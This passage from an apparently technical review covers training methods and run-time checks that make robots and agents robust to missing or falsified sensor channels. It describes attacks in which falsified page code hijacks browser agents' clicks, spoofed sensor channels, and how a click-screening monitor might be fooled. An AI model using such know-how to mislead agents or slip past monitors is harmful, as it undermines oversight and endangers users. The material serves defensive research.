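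This argument is sound when people know what the source is, control it, and can rely on the agent to keep using it. Training guarantees none of these conditions. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the channel a network learns to use can depend on its random starting weights and differ between classes of object. An auditor who checked only the main source would also have missed the attacks by Cheng and colleagues, which targeted the camera input of detectors that relied mainly on LiDAR.

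The input an agent learns to rely on may also be the wrong one for oversight. A robot that relies only on the scene is predictable, but whoever arranges the objects controls it, rather than the person giving instructions. The robots that ignored a different instruction on LIBERO-Object were very consistent, but that didn't make them easier to command.

Engineers can get the advantages of a single source by choosing it themselves. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they removed a robot's joint readings and overhead camera, which made it clear which sensors it could use. Designers can't remove the instruction if people are to direct the robot in words, so they have to include training situations in which only the instruction shows what to do, including some in which it tells the robot to wait or stop.

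## Training methods and run-time checks that restore the use of several inputs

In ordinary training, a robot that ignores its second camera can score as well as one that uses both. Engineers can change the training so that an agent scores lower when it ignores a channel, or leave the agent unchanged and check its actions before it carries them out.

### Hiding channels during training

*Channel dropout* hides whole channels at random during training, so the network has to manage with the rest. The half-volume example shows what this changes. Channel A delivers s, channel B delivers 0.5s, and the target is s. Let a and b be the shares of s that the two channels supply to a linear model's output. Ordinary training requires only that a + b = 1, so a split of 99.5% and 0.5% is as good as any other. Now suppose that training sometimes hides one channel and doubles the other's contribution to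 make up for it. The model is right in every case only if

$$a+b=1,\qquad 2a=1,\qquad 2b=1,$$

so each channel must supply half. The collapsed solutions no longer fit the data.

The doubling is needed because, without it, each channel would have to supply all of s when alone but only half when both are present, and a linear model can't do both. If the three situations (both channels, only the first, only the second) are equally common, the model's best compromise is to take two thirds of s from each channel, which gives 1.33s with both channels and 0.67s with one. A network therefore needs either this rescaling or a signal indicating which channels are missing.

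Liu and colleagues used rescaling in 2017 for their simulated racing car. During training, the car received one of the seven combinations of its three sensors, chosen at random with equal probability. They also penalized the policy when different combinations led to different actions. The trained policy could drive even without the laser and the images. Its sensitivity to the physical and laser inputs, relative to the images, fell from 1.65 to 1.28 with one learning algorithm and from 1.46 to 1.17 with another, where 1 means equal sensitivity. Noise lowered the policy's score by 9.8%. The method slightly lowered the final score in training.

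In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* (2024), Peri, Pandit and colleagues used the other option, a signal for missing sensors. They trained Cassie, a two-legged robot, with a list of ones and zeros that marked which joint sensors were working. An ordinary policy fell over whenever a shin sensor failed. The new policy kept walking with all four of the tested sensors missing, but it walked faster than commanded, covering 8 feet in 7.7 seconds instead of about 9.7. Each condition had only two trials. In their simulated tasks, which used another learning algorithm, the method made training 72% longer on average, or 27% longer excluding one set of simple walking tasks.

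Stopping isn't always a safe response to a failed sensor. Cassie fell when the researchers cut its power during a squat. A robot like this needs a policy that can keep it upright with its remaining sensors.

### When random dropout fails

Later results for random dropout are mixed. In the box-closing task of Tang and colleagues, hiding the colour image or the point cloud at random raised success from 86% to 100% at the easiest level and from 70% to 94% at the middle level. At the hardest level, success was 95% with or without dropout. Changing the architecture to fuse the two inputs early, with dropout still in place, cut success to 0% at the easiest and middle levels and to 46% at the hardest.

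Yang and colleagues, who described the robot that stopped at the shelf, found no benefit from adding random dropout to π0.5. In simulated object handling with all cameras intact, the policy with dropout succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the ordinary policy. With one useful camera left, both succeeded 2.8% of the time.

One likely reason is that dropout relies on the remaining channels being enough for the task. If only the head camera shows which bin holds a toy, the network can only guess when that camera is hidden, and it learns nothing about the toy's location from those training examples. Colour images and point clouds contain much of the same information, so the task is usually still solvable with one of them hidden. On a moving robot, the most useful camera changes over time, but random dropout hides cameras regardless of which one is needed at that moment.

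In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot by sometimes hiding the input channel that its network had just attended to most. The robot received three camera images (treated as one channel), an instruction, and the currents in its motors, which indicate contact. At each training step, they added up the attention that the action-producing part of the network gave each channel. At the next step, they hid the channel with the highest total in some of the examples. The probability of hiding it rose to 60% during training and returned to zero by the end.

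They also rewarded the network for spreading its attention. If p_m is the share of attention on channel m, the loss was

$$L=L_{\text{task}}-0.001\,H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_m p_m\log p_m.$$

H is largest, at about 1.10, when the three shares are equal. If 95% of the attention goes to the cameras, H is at most 0.23.

The researchers ran five trials of each of six tasks. In the camera-loss condition, the software had a 10% chance of blanking all three cameras together each time the robot planned its next short sequence of movements.

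| Task | Ordinary, cameras working | Ordinary, camera loss | Targeted, cameras working | Targeted, camera loss | Random, cameras working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle up | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away trash | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
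| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

The difference between 2 and 15 successes under camera loss is very unlikely to be chance. The results for single tasks are much less certain, because a robot that truly succeeds half the time would score 0 or 5 in about one of every 16 sets of five trials. Targeted dropout may still have made the robot worse at the zipper task. The robot trained with it never grasped the tab, a step that requires precise vision, but Shikada and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause.

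The random dropout version also lacked the reward for spreading attention, so its result doesn't show that random choice was at fault. It didn't hide the cameras too often, since it picked them for dropout in a third of its steps, compared with about half for the targeted version. But it picked the instruction in a third of its steps, compared with 5% for the targeted version, and this may have affected the result.

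It's also unclear how much the dropout contributed. Before any dropout began, the attention reward alone had brought the shares to 29% for language, 37% for vision and 34% for motor currents, the same as at the end of training. A version trained with only that reward would have helped show whether dropout added anything. Balanced attention is also weak evidence of balanced use here, much weaker than the camera-loss trials, because the training rewarded balanced attention directly and a network can attend to a channel without using the information in it.

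### Telling training which camera matters

To correct the shelf robot, Yang and colleagues proposed *evidence-gated regularization*, which uses knowledge of the task to decide which cameras should count at each moment. For each frame and camera, the training software measures how much of the image the handled object fills. If the object is visible, the software adds 0.3 times the area of whatever the object interacts with, such as a shelf. It then divides each camera's score by the highest one to get an evidence score E between 0 and 1.

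Suppose the object fills 4% of the head camera's image and the shelf fills 20%. The head camera's raw score is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.10. If the object and shelf each fill 10% of the right wrist camera's image, that camera's raw score is 0.13. If neither is visible to the left wrist camera, its raw score is 0. The evidence scores are 0.77 for the head camera, 1 for the right wrist camera and 0 for the left wrist camera.

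These scores control two additions to the training loss. Let π(o) be the network's output with all cameras, π(o without m) its output with camera m disturbed, and π(only m) its output with every other camera disturbed:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\sum_m w_{\text{inv}}(E_m)\,\lVert \pi(o)-\pi(o\text{ without }m)\rVert^2,$$

$$L_{\text{suff}}=\sum_m w_{\text{suff}}(E_m)\,\lVert \pi(o)-\pi(\text{only }m)\rVert^2.$$

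The *invariance loss* L_inv applies only when E is below 0.2, and penalises the network if disturbing a useless camera changes its output. The *sufficiency loss* L_suff applies only when E is above 0.5, and penalises the network if it acts differently when it has just one useful camera. The invariance weight grows linearly to 1 at the bottom of the E scale, and the sufficiency weight grows linearly to 1 at the top. In the example, the left wrist camera gets an invariance weight of 1, the right wrist camera a sufficiency weight of 1, and the head camera a sufficiency weight of 0.54.

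| Condition | Simulation, ordinary | Simulation, evidence gating | Real robot, ordinary | Real robot, evidence gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cameras intact | 12.5% | 16.4% | 28 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Useless camera disturbed | 9.4% | 16.5% | 21 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Only one useful camera intact | 2.8% | 6.1% | 10 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Unfamiliar object in view | – | – | 12 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

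The gains are statistically significant in both settings when cameras are disturbed, but not when all cameras are intact. The simulation favours the method somewhat, because Yang and colleagues used the same kind of evidence score to train the policy and to decide which cameras counted as useless in the test. The real-robot tests with unfamiliar objects avoid this problem. With only the useful sensor intact, the robot with touch sensors succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, up from 8, but its gain with an unfamiliar object (from 11 to 14) could be due to chance.

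The method adds no computation when the robot runs. In training, it takes three passes through the network per step instead of one, and someone has to specify which objects matter and get software to outline them in every frame. This is feasible for picking up a can but harder for a task such as turning an object over in the hand, where nobody can easily say in advance which signal matters.

### Rewarding a robot for using its instruction

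Hiding the cameras is a poor way to make a robot listen, because most instructions make no sense without a scene. Lian and colleagues instead proposed to reward actions that reveal which instruction the robot received. With v for the images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action, the reward is a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\log p(\ell\mid a,v)-\log p(\ell\mid v)=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid v,\ell)}{p(a\mid v)}.$$

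The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. If a scene allows four equally likely tasks and the robot's action identifies which one it is doing, the probability of the instruction rises from 0.25 to 1, and the reward is 2 bits. If the robot acts as it would have without an instruction, the reward is zero.

But averaged over the demonstrations, this reward equals the mutual information between instruction and action given the scene, so it is zero when each scene appears with only one task. The objective can make better use of any ambiguity in the data, but it can't add more. Lian and colleagues describe collecting more ambiguous scenes as the fundamental solution.

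LangForce uses 64 special tokens to pass information from the image-and-text model to the part that produces movements. Training uses two arrangements, one with the tokens after the instruction, so they can draw on it, and one with the tokens before it, so they can draw only on the images. The ratio term rewards the model when tokens from the image-only arrangement help it predict the words of the instruction.

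This term differs slightly from the ratio in the formula. Tokens that depend only on the images can't contain any information about the instruction that the images don't, so with a perfect predictor the term would always be zero. The term may still help, for example by making the tokens represent objects in a way that language can refer to, but the derivation doesn't explain the gains.

| Test | Same model with ordinary training | LangForce |
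|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four simulated tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa, 24 simulated tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Real robot, one block of a familiar colour | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Real robot, one block of a new colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Real robot, four vegetables | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 |

On SimplerEnv, adding the tokens without the new objective gave a success rate of 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. However, a robot can also succeed more often because it grasps better. Changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same would test more directly whether the robot follows it. The extra arrangement adds no computation when the robot runs and some during training, though the two arrangements can share much of it.

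### A missing channel and a false one

Dropout, evidence gating and the likelihood ratio all prepare an agent for inputs that are missing, disturbed or easy to neglect. None of the experiments above included an attacker who used false inputs to mislead the agent, and a method that helps when an input is missing can still leave the agent vulnerable to a false one.

In the linear model, after dropout with rescaling, each of the two channels supplies half the output. If channel A goes silent and the software detects this, the model doubles B's contribution and its output is exactly right. If A instead reports a position 30 m too far ahead, the output is off by 15 m, whereas a model that relied only on B would be unaffected. Dropout therefore halves the error an attacker can cause through the favoured channel, but also lets an attacker cause errors through the other one.

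A larger network could in principle learn to notice when cameras A and B disagree. Dropout doesn't teach this, because its training examples contain missing channels but no false ones. It teaches the network to act on either camera alone, which may make the agent easier to deceive through each of them. The sufficiency loss has the same weakness, since it trains a robot to act on one camera when the others show something unhelpful. The claim that these methods make deception easier is an inference, but it would be easy to test by running single-channel swaps on a policy before and after such training.

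Cassie's policy also depends on an input that identifies failed sensors. Peri and colleagues leave the detection of failures to another system. An attacker who could make that system reject the uncompromised sensors would leave the robot with only the spoofed one.

### Training a network to find the false channel

Yang and colleagues, who broke a car detector by falsifying any one of its three channels, also trained a defence. It adds a small network that compares the features from all the channels to find one that doesn't match the others. With three channels, the network outputs four probabilities, one for each channel being false and one for none being false.

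The detector then combines its features in four ways, once with all three channels and once without each of them. If z_i is the combination that leaves out channel i, z_4 is the one that uses everything, and o_i are the four probabilities, the result is

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{4}o_i\,z_i.$$

If the comparing network is 95% sure that the camera image is false, 95% of the result comes from the combination that excludes the image. During training, the researchers attacked each channel in turn and adjusted the comparing network and the layers that combine the features. They did not change the networks that extract features from each channel.

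| Task | False channel | Ordinary training | Odd-one-out training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cars (average precision, %) | Camera image | 14.3 | 85.1 |
| | Depth from LiDAR | 1.6 | 87.8 |
| | Depth from stereo cameras | 3.6 | 89.8 |
| Naming a kitchen action's verb (accuracy, %) | Video frames | 0.1 | 48.0 |
| | Motion | 0.2 | 48.5 |
| | Sound | 0.1 | 46.5 |

Unlike the other training methods, this one was tested against an attacker who knew the whole defence and calculated each false input to defeat it. Training on attacks was not enough by itself. An earlier method, which learned how much of each channel to let through, was trained on the same kind of attack and reached only 42% to 57% for cars.

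The defenses changed performance only slightly when there was no attack. Precision for cars fell from 93.5% to 90.6%, and accuracy for verbs rose from 59.0% to 61.5%. In the car detector, only about 3% of the weights needed training on attacks.

The defence works best when the channels are redundant. For cars, the comparing network identified the false channel in 94% to 98% of cases. In the kitchen videos, where the information in sound, motion and images overlaps less, it identified the false channel in 73% to 89% of cases, and it wrongly flagged a channel in a third of the cases with no attack.

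It also needs at least two honest channels to outnumber the false one. Yang and colleagues did not test attacks on several channels at once, which could break this requirement. The attacks they tested were digital and limited in size, and a stronger attack, or one found by a better search, might still get through.

### What a vote can guarantee

A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the agent's answer. Yang and colleagues noted that work on such proofs had mostly covered single-input models. Counting votes gives a simple guarantee for several channels.

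Suppose a robot has a separate network for each channel, and each network votes for one bin. An attacker who controls one channel can at worst move one vote from the leading bin to its rival, which reduces the lead by two. If the lead is at least three votes, the winner can't change. If the attacker controls s channels, the lead must be more than 2s votes to guarantee that the winner stays the same.

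Averaging the networks' scores does not give the same guarantee as voting, because one false input can produce a score extreme enough to outweigh two genuine ones. In a vote, each network counts only once, however extreme its score.

The guarantee covers only whether the answer changes, not whether it was right. If each network picks the correct one of two bins 90% of the time, with independent errors, the vote is right this often:

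| Channels | No attack | Attacker controls one fixed channel | Attacker sees every vote, then picks a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 97.2% | 81.0% | 72.9% |
| Five | 99.1% | 94.8% | 91.9% |

With three channels and an attacker who sees every vote, the robot is safe only when all three networks were right before the attack. Each channel also needs a complete network that can do the task alone, so the method can't use information that exists only in the combination of two channels, such as an instruction and the scene it refers to.

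### Checking a click before it happens

A browser agent usually has only two views of a page, so a vote can't settle a conflict between them. A run-time check can instead examine the disputed part of the screen more closely. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often followed false page code even though they could read the screen. They compared three such checks with no defence, using the same click tasks and four open models.

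The *priority prompt* was an instruction to the agent to trust the screenshot. The *certificate check* cropped the image around the element the agent had selected to click, used the model to judge whether the crop showed the target, and blocked the click if it didn't. The *consistency gate* made the same check, but when the check failed, it searched the other elements on the screen for one whose image did show the target.

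The tests used two kinds of conflict between the page code and the screen. In one, the code had the text of two elements swapped, and in the other, it listed an element that wasn't on the screen. A hijack is a click that follows the false code. The error rate also counts unfinished tasks.

| Remedy | Swapped text: hijacks | Swapped text: errors | Absent element: hijacks | Absent element: errors | Extra queries per action |
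|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% | 69–95% | 76–99% | 0 |
| Priority prompt | 92–97% | 95–100% | 63–95% | 73–99% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 96–100% | 0% | 79–99% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 56–75% | 3–7% | 46–66% | 1.8–2.0 |

The prompt barely helped, although a similar one had nearly closed the gap when gpt-5.4 only had to answer questions. These agents could click only by naming an entry in the false list, so they went back to using the channel they had been told to distrust.

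The certificate check refused 59% to 77% of the conflicted actions. These refusals prevented most of the wrong clicks, but the agent completed almost no additional tasks. For an agent that can send money or delete files, a refusal is much better than a wrong click, and a person can take over after a refusal. The consistency gate was the only remedy that reduced both hijacks and errors, but it still failed in about half to three quarters of the conflicts. On crowded phone screens it needed 3.3 to 5.5 queries per action and fixed fewer errors.

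The gate's value also depends on how common conflicts are. When the two views agreed, the gate changed the agents' results by at most 4 percentage points. If that entire change were extra errors, the gate would reduce total errors from swapped text only when conflicts affected more than about 8% to 14% of actions. A site with live prices might reach that level, but a typical page probably wouldn't. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so it understates the gate's value where wrong clicks do lasting harm.

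This comparison used fixed edits to create the conflicts, so it did not test an attacker who knew about the check. Such an attacker might leave the text alone and falsify the coordinates in the page code, which the gate relies on.

The certificate check and the gate both rely on the agent's own model to look again, so they can repeat its mistakes. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the check outside the agent. A small separate model compares the image around each proposed click with stored examples of permitted and forbidden buttons. It also compares the agent's written reasoning with examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions, and blocks the click if either comparison flags a problem. The check takes about 14 milliseconds.

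The two comparisons catch different problems. In 20 scenarios with identical grey buttons, such as "Send", the image comparison caught none of the dangerous clicks and the reasoning comparison caught them all. On 260 real screenshots with simulated clicks, the best combination blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and 11.2% of the correct ones. If 5% of an agent's clicks were wrong, the check would stop about 44 wrong clicks and 106 correct ones out of every 1,000. Most alarms would therefore be false, and a person who had to review each one might start approving clicks without looking.

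The check also blocked the forbidden button in all eight controlled scenarios involving a doctored screenshot. But Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs a button or a piece of reasoning to fool the checking model. The check judges each click separately, so it can't detect a harmful sequence of individually harmless clicks, and it doesn't examine what the agent types. It also needs its own trustworthy screenshot, because the agent's doctored one would show the same harmless button in the check's image comparison.
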